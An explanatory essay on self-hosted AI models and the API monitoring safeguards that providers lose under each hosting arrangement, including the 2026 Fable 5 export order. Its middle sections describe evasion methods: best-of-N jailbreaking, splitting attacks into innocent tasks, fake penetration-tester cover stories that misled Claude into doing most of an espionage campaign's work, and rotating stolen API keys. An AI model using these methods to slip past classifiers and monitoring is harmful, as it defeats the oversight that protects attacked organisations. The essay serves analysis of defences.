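# Self-hosted AI models and safeguards that depend on API monitoring

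## Ways of hosting a model and what each leaves the provider able to do

Self-hosting means running an AI model on computers that its user controls. Most firms and public bodies instead send requests to a model that its developer runs, through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call another. The difference matters for safety because the companies that develop the most capable models (the providers) rely on running them to catch misuse. They monitor the traffic, enforce a usage policy (their rules on what people may do with the model), and cut off those who break it. Many of their customers now want models on terms that would make some or all of this impossible.

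The French armed forces ministry is one such customer. In January 2026 it awarded Mistral AI, a Paris-based provider, a framework agreement that gives the forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models. Mistral said it would deploy its products on France's own infrastructure and adapt them to defence data (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). In June the ministry declared defence AI an essential security interest, which lets it use exceptional purchasing procedures. The ministry wrote that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control the dependencies it accepts (Ministère des Armées, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle*).

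Mistral was willing to work this way. But when Anthropic, the American provider of the Claude models, launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, it required customers to accept that their data would be kept for 30 days. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it wanted to research attacks on the model's safeguards and shut down any that succeeded. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, so it cannot send a provider any data for this research. A ministry would therefore have had to choose between Fable 5 and its own air-gapped network.

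### Weights, refusals and classifiers

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Running a model to get an answer is called inference. Fine-tuning changes the weights through a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Mistral is using it to adapt models to military work, and an attacker can use it to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

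That caution shows up as refusals, in which the model declines a dangerous request. Providers train this behavior into the model, so it is part of the weights and is copied along with them. A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, such as ordinary programming questions and requests for help with a cyberattack. The provider can run one on the model's inputs, its outputs, or both.

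A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these defences. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought it likely that someone eventually would, and suspected that no provider can currently make a model that resists every attack. It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to rely on monitoring for the rest. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the model still refuses requests, but the classifiers are present only if someone installs them, and the provider can no longer monitor use.

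OpenAI made much the same point in August 2025 when it released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns developers and enterprises that they will sometimes need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into OpenAI's own service. OpenAI has also released an open-weight classifier, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, so a self-hosting customer can rebuild part of those protections. But the customer is then the one who sees what the classifier flags, which is little help if the customer, or someone inside it, is misusing the model.

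### Five provider functions

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model altogether. Some of these overlap, and the list leaves out identity checks, which Toh and Jain require elsewhere in their scheme. For comparing ways of hosting a model, five functions are enough:

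- Checking identity, that is, finding out which person or organisation is behind an account before giving it access.
- Screening requests one at a time, with classifiers that can block a prompt or an answer.
- Linking activity over time. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces may give the screen nothing to catch in any single request.
- Patching, for example replacing a classifier or retraining the model after somebody finds a jailbreak.
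- Revocation, which ends a customer's ability to use a model already supplied.

Linking needs the most data. Anthropic argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that effective detection requires storing data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. Revocation needs no customer data, only control of the machine or of something it depends on. A hosting arrangement can therefore remove the provider's ability to do one without affecting the other.

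Toh and Jain compare hosted models with public ones. They write that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses every means of controlling that copy, which is true of weights on the open internet. Much of what governments and firms are now buying falls between these two cases.

### From the ordinary API to open weights

With an ordinary API, the provider keeps the weights and all five functions. But when a customer reaches the model through a cloud company, either company may hold the prompts. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, for its own API and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock, and Google is the processor on one of the two Google Cloud versions. When the 30-day rule applied to Bedrock customers, Anthropic told them that the retained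 data would stay in Amazon's cloud.

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what the provider keeps after it returns an answer. Anthropic grants ZDR agreements case by case. Under them, it does not store inputs or outputs except where it must to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it does keep the results of its safety classifiers. Prompts still pass through machines run by the provider or its cloud partner, so identity checks, screening, patching and revocation all remain possible. Linking becomes much harder, because the provider has the classifier results but not the conversations behind them.

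Anthropic at first decided that this was not enough for its strongest models. The terms in Anthropic's *Covered models* ruled out ZDR for those models on every platform, including third-party clouds. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement less than three months after the launch, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

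A sovereign cloud runs the model in data centres that a local operator manages under local law, often using foreign technology. The United Arab Emirates is building its government's AI on one, in partnership with Microsoft and the local firm Core42, according to Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025). The same technical setup is also used without a national aim. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes a cloud company that offers Google's Gemini models from its own data centres, air-gapped if the client wishes. The operator of such a site can check identities, keep logs and shut the model down. The provider can do these things only as far as the contract obliges the operator to help, and its patches take effect only once the operator installs them.

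A sealed appliance is a machine on the customer's premises that holds the provider's model, which the customer can use but is not meant to open. Keeping the weights unreadable there takes special hardware, and how well that hardware works is a separate question. Google sells something close to this. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* offers Gemini on Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre, with a link to Google. It also offers an air-gapped version that, Google Cloud says, needs no external network. Early users include three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. In April 2026 Google Cloud added its latest Gemini Flash models, in preview, for connected sites.

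What a provider can still do with an appliance depends mostly on the network link between them. Without that link, the provider knows which organisation bought the appliance but nothing about the people using it. Classifiers inside the appliance can keep screening, but the provider doesn't see their results. Patches have to wait for a physical delivery. The provider can't revoke access remotely unless it has built in something like a licence that expires.

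A provider can also license its weights to a single customer. France's agreement with Mistral appears to be an example. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* describes Mistral's products as able to run self-hosted or on the customer's premises, and an ordinary installation of that kind puts a copy of the weights on machines the customer runs. The licence limits what the customer may do with the copy, but the customer can do whatever its engineers are capable of. The provider still knows whom it supplied and can offer newer versions, but to revoke the old one it needs the customer's cooperation or a court order.

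A provider that releases a model's weights openly cannot even check who is using it. OpenAI released its open-weight models with a usage policy, but acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals and that it would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. This lack of provider control also appeals to legitimate customers. In June 2026, the software company Palantir announced that it would bring NVIDIA's Nemotron open models to US agencies on air-gapped systems. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that the agencies can train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights.

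Contracts can shift several of the entries below, especially for the sovereign cloud and the appliance.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read prompts | Who can update the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Provider or its cloud partner | Provider or cloud partner, for as long as it keeps them | Provider | Provider, cloud partner, or a government with power over either |
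| API with zero data retention | Provider or its cloud partner | Provider or cloud partner during processing; later only under the stated exceptions | Provider | Provider, cloud partner, or a government with power over either |
| Sovereign cloud | Local operator, perhaps in a form it cannot read | Local operator; provider if the operator passes them on | Provider prepares updates, operator installs them | Operator or its government; provider if the service needs its licence or support |
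| Sealed appliance | Customer has the box; the design aims to keep the weights from it | Customer; provider if a connected box reports back | Provider, over the link or by delivery | Customer; provider if it has a link or has set an expiry date |
| Weights licensed to one customer | Provider and customer | Customer | Customer, as far as the licence allows | Customer; provider only by legal action |
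| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the machines | Anyone, for their own copy | Whoever runs the machines |

People who use open-weight models do not always host them themselves. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs so much hardware that most users will rent it from a hosting company, which can then do roughly what the provider can do in the first row.

### Four customer wants

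Customers and vendors tend to call all of this sovereignty. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses a narrower, useful meaning, the ability to build, run and maintain AI without an external provider's continued cooperation, and observes that an organisation without this ability is exposed to changes in prices, terms, permitted uses and access. Even this meaning combines several wants. A customer may want confidentiality (no outsider can read its data), continuity (no outsider can switch the model off), authority over use (it decides which lawful uses to allow) or control of the model (it can inspect it, keep it at one version or modify it). Different arrangements serve these wants, and customers who ask for one often buy an arrangement that serves another.

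Buyers most often confuse confidentiality with continuity. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

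Customers on the big cloud platforms lost access to the models at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, so it made no difference whose cloud a customer used. Keeping the prompts in a domestic data centre could not have helped either. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

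Storing data locally protects confidentiality less than people expect. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, which requires data to stay on machines in the country, from data sovereignty, which also covers the technology that stores and processes the data. Localisation does not stop foreign entities from accessing and managing the data, nor does it reduce dependence on foreign clouds, APIs and models.

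For continuity, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping locally stored weights as a fallback, along with enough machines to run them. The machines are the expensive part. Kimi K3's developer suggests configurations of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. An air-gapped appliance could also have kept working through the June order, at least technically, but its owner would still have depended on the provider for every later patch.

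An appliance gives its owner far less authority over use than the weights would, because the refusals and classifiers inside it apply the provider's rules. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the conflict between Anthropic and the US government over the company's policies does not arise when the government controls the weights. This seems correct as a description of practical power, but it overlooks that a licence to one customer can still legally forbid particular uses, although the provider would have trouble finding out about them.

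Control of the model is the hardest thing for a customer to get. An API customer has little of it, because the provider decides when a version changes or retires. Open weights give the most control, since the customer can freeze its copy or retrain it, but they still come with whatever their developer put into them. *Project Greenhouse* gives the example of a Chinese open-weight model that may deny the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026), Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, says that a company can run a model entirely on its own servers and have very little idea how it works or what it might do. Inspecting a model properly takes people who can test and retrain it, and none of the six arrangements supplies them.

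## How a provider detects and stops misuse through its API

A provider runs several checks on a request to a hosted model before returning the answer, and it can examine the request again for as long as it keeps a record. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic was willing to release Fable 5 to the general public because of its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this approach as defence in depth, in which each layer is imperfect but the layers together make the model very difficult to misuse.

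The layers need different information, so they also differ in how much a customer has to give up for them to work.

| Layer | What it needs | Who must hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Name, organisation, payment details, network address | Whoever opens the account |
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | Nobody beyond the machine that runs the model |
| Classifiers | The prompt and the answer, during processing | Whoever runs the model |
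| Logging | Prompts and answers, stored with the account and time | Provider, cloud partner or customer, if the monitoring software can read them |
| Linking | Stored records from many sessions and accounts | Someone able to compare them, ideally across customers |
| Human review | The flagged conversation and some knowledge of the customer's work | A person with permission to read it |
| Suspension | The account or key to cut off | Whoever controls access |
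| Patching | Examples of the attack that worked | Provider, which retrains the classifier or the model |
| Warnings | The victims' identities, often from the prompts | Whoever investigates |

### Checks before the answer

A provider can learn little about someone's intentions from an email address and a payment card, and criminals can fake or steal both. Better identity checks mostly help in the later layers, because a provider that knows who is asking can block less. Anthropic aims to block penetration testing (a practice attack on a system, with its owner's permission) on Fable 5 until it can limit it to people it knows to be legitimate. It has also set up a verification programme for life scientists, and members get more permissive biology safeguards.

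A model deciding whether to refuse a request cannot check what the user says. Someone who wants help breaking into a network may claim that the owner hired them to test it, which is a real job. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a later version, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so newer models do not reliably handle such claims better.

After a researcher published an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that persuading the model not to refuse does not switch off the classifiers. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request. They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, and all high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability). High-risk dual uses help attackers a great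 deal but are also part of a security professional's ordinary work. Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to go through, but still blocks a large fraction. Benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, should pass.

The line between these categories is blurry, so Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier fires, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

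The margin is one reason Anthropic can accept narrow jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests that were harmless anyway. Amazon researchers found such a prompt within days of the launch, and their report led to the June export order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

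This incident revealed that companies and governments had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

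Universal jailbreaks are so dangerous because they work on a wide range of requests. A real attack takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak may have to find another one for the next step. The provider can sometimes detect that search. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A few hundred of these in a row are hard to miss, even though each may look unremarkable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to explain why the company wanted to store prompts.

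Stored examples also help with patching. Anthropic runs a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user without their having to install it.

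### Linking requests over time

Even a classifier that nobody could jailbreak would miss some attacks if it checked only one request at a time. An attack on a company's network consists largely of things that system administrators do every day, like listing the machines on the network, testing whether a password works and copying a database. If every step also occurs in innocent work, no setting of the classifier will block the attacker without also blocking the administrator. The combination distinguishes the attacker, because one person is doing all of these things, in a suspicious order, to a company that has not agreed to it.

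Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group disguised its attacks that year. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

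A single exchange may contain no evidence of fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play about three quarters of the people presented to users. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the app was charging users who thought they were talking to real people.

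Finding patterns like these requires comparing far more conversations than people could read, so Anthropic has used classifiers and automated tools that summarise large volumes of conversations. A provider can also link accounts that share payment details, network addresses or long stretches of identical instructions. In one case, Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news websites to a single account because they all ran on the same infrastructure.

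Anthropic is replacing the 30-day retention rule with records that the customer stores. Under the 30-day rule, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations by default. If an automated system flagged something, one of a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log that the reviewer could not alter recorded the access.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

As an illustration, suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. This produces 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so slightly fewer than 1 in 100 flags are real misuse.

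At five minutes per flag, reviewing every flag would take more than 100 people working full time. A better detection rate would barely help, because the system misses only one malicious request. The provider would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000 harmless requests, for half of its flags to be correct.

The harm from wrongly flagging harmless requests depends on what happens after a flag. If the system sends 10,000 harmless requests to a weaker model, users will be annoyed, but most will still get a decent answer. Banning those users or reporting them to the police would be absurd. A provider can therefore reasonably let a classifier block requests on its own, but needs more evidence before taking harsher action.

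Grouping the flags by account supplies a lot of that evidence. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all the malicious ones. That account will collect about 99 flags in a day, while an innocent account will average one every ten days. If false alarms occur at random, about 15 innocent accounts will get three or more flags on a given day, and almost certainly none will get five. A provider that reviewed only the accounts with at least five flags would find the attacker and spend almost no time on innocent accounts.

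The attacker can respond by sending one request from each of 100 accounts. Most of these accounts will get a single flag, and so will thousands of innocent ones. The provider has to work out that the 100 accounts belong together, so it wants to compare records across accounts as well as within them.

False alarms aren't really random either. A security consultancy may trigger the classifier all day, and its flags will look much like an attacker's. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs to know who the customer is and whether the target's owner agreed to the test. The customer usually has this information and the provider often doesn't, which is a good reason to involve the customer in the review, at least when the customer is not the suspect.

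### Campaigns that Anthropic found

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get their leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and, when relevant, share what they learned with governments and others.

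Anthropic detected the Chinese group in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the human operators mostly chose targets and approved the next stage. Their cover story deceived Claude for a while, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic did not say how long the group had been active before it was detected.

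In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying account. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the hacker broke into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and then built a dark web search engine where visitors could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

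Anthropic also disrupted several criminal groups it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it connected to the group and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims to repair the damage.

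Anthropic does not explain how it detected the hacktivist or the ShinyHunters affiliates, but it says it first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence. So some of the successes in these reports are not evidence that monitoring finds misuse by itself, though the provider's records were probably still useful after the tip.

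In all three hacking campaigns, the attackers had broken into organisations before Anthropic stopped them. Break-ins can be very fast. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitoring system that takes days to detect a pattern cannot prevent a break-in like that, but the provider can then stop the attacker from using its model for the next one and warn victims who may not know about the theft. Anthropic sometimes catches influence operations earlier, because it sees the material while people are still producing it, and it stopped several before they had built an audience.

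### Where monitoring falls short

A stolen key gets a thief past the account check, because the provider has already checked the key's rightful owner. The thief also gets free computing power, and the attack appears under the owner's name. The French hacktivist wrote a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and then rotated among them, so that the malicious requests blended in with those of legitimate customers. Another criminal stole keys to several providers' models from an AI vendor's testing environment, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

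Anthropic argues that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal activity. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to ask respectable customers to accept monitoring. A bank that would never misuse a model can still have its API keys stolen, and the provider needs some record of what the bank normally does to notice that someone else is using its account.

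Resellers make it even harder to tell from an account who is using a model, because they may spread one user's requests over thousands of accounts and send requests from several unconnected users through the same account. They open these accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people whom the provider would turn away. Anthropic attributed one such operation to Alibaba and accused the company of using Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

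People whose prompts arrive this way may not know that they are using the provider's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about an individual, believing that Kimi was processing it. Anthropic caught the scheme through monitoring, but the monitoring also let an American company see data whose owners had never agreed to send it there.

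A provider also sees only what happens on its own models. The dating-app operators used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest short replies and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other providers. Such sharing helps once one provider has noticed something, but it helps less when a scheme looks innocent to each provider separately.

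Attackers can also move to whichever provider has the weakest safeguards. Employees of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, first tried to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but gave up when its safeguards degraded their results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This is decent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards work, but it also suggests that some of the benefit is lost unless other providers match them. An attacker who finds the safeguards on every hosted model too strict can still run an open-weight model.

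Legitimate defenders have a harder time moving. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing and exploit development for everyone, including the security teams that do this work every week to find weaknesses before criminals do. Forrester pointed out that customers depend on this control, but Anthropic alone decides how sensitive it is. Forrester also predicted that the first document security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts that get around the classifiers. If so, some jailbreak attempts will come from people the model should be helping, and monitoring will produce more false alarms.

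Biologists fared worse, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its classifier and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85%. People can now ask about their lab results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research. The improvement shows that a provider can remove many false alarms with a few weeks' work, and that the first version was crude.

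The share of misuse that the whole system catches is much harder to estimate. The figure of over 99% for the new cybersecurity classifier applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. That is valuable outside evidence of how well the safeguards resist attack, but it does not measure what share of real campaigns the monitoring finds.

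Counts of banned accounts also can't show what share of misuse a provider detects. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Even a complete count of bans would leave out the attackers whom nobody noticed. An outside evaluator could better estimate the detection rate by staging campaigns without telling the monitoring team and counting how many the team caught.

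Anthropic's September 2026 report includes only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos models, in which a company copied the model's abilities. The safeguards may have put other attackers off, as they did Zhipu's staff, or some attacks may have gone undetected. Fable 5 had also been on general release for only about two of the months covered, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of other cases.

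Anthropic does not seem satisfied with its own safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), it will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

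## Why governments and firms want models they host themselves

Most customers of a hosted model will never misuse it, but they still have to send their prompts to the provider or its cloud partner, accept refusals aimed at criminals, and rely on an account that someone else can suspend. Running the model themselves would spare them some of this. Governments and firms that want to do so have four aims: confidentiality, continuity, authority over use, and control of the model. The case for self-hosting is much stronger for some of these aims than for others.

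### Confidentiality

Customers often have no right to share the data they want to keep secret. A law firm must keep its clients' information confidential, and a hospital must do the same for its patients. Neither can waive that duty just because an AI company has good security. An API customer also can't check where its prompts go. Moonshot's customers, for example, did not know that some of their prompts were going to Claude.

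Foreign law adds to the problem. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the company stores it abroad. A German agency that uses an American company's data centre in Frankfurt therefore gets little protection from an American warrant. The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) partly in response to this risk, writing that foreign data-access laws may conflict with fundamental rights and data protection in the EU. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission thinks the EU's agreement with the United States on personal data transfers leaves this dependence on foreign providers in place.

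Self-hosting prevents a provider from handing over a customer's prompts, because the provider never receives them. An air-gapped appliance does this as well as an open-weight model, even if the customer can't read the appliance's weights. But neither protects the data from the customer's own staff or from hackers, and a small firm may be worse at keeping hackers out than a large cloud company.

### Continuity and the June 2026 order

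Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model, transferring it within a foreign country, or giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in response.

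Anthropic's other models kept working, and most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, though switching took some effort. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. Companies also had to check whether their validation procedures and promises to clients allowed the substitute.

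#### The dispute over the jailbreak

Commerce's letter did not explain the danger. Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggest officials feared the jailbreak would let attackers find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits.

Anthropic replied the same day, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. By its account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, new releases would more or less stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

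Anthropic's first account was a little too mild, since the Amazon researchers had also got the model to write an exploit. Anthropic was probably right on the main point, because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The government also lifted the order after only 18 days. But Anthropic ran the tests of weaker models itself and published them only on 30 June, so an official who had to decide on 12 June had much less evidence.

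#### The legal basis

Commerce cited two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Another, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

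It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

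The government might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. That argument is doubtful, according to the essay, because the same regulations don't treat showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer executes, as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

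These doubts concern API access. According to the essay, handing over the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The US government may therefore have a stronger legal claim to stop a foreign customer from receiving its own copy of an American model, but much less practical ability to stop the model once the copy has arrived.

#### Trusted partners

The order treated allies and rivals alike. On 15 June the European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At their meeting in France that week, G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron of France said wider access was in Washington's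 own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026).

The first exemptions did little for the allies. On 26 June Lutnick excused certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Customers could not solve the problem just by avoiding Anthropic, because another developer announced the same day that it was limiting its new models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

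In a more radical proposal, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. A German politician had proposed something similar in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Pröll offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the move would work and admitted that people would be sceptical.

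The June order also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so on paper it would have applied to models hosted in a European data centre. A European office would not help unless Anthropic also moved outside US jurisdiction. The Decoder objected that Europe would need to build its own AI infrastructure to be sovereign.

#### Lifting the controls

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported him as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had committed to give US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat intelligence before publication, and supply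 computing power for government testing. These are reasonable requests for a government to make, but foreign customers had no part in negotiating the arrangement under which they got Fable 5 back.

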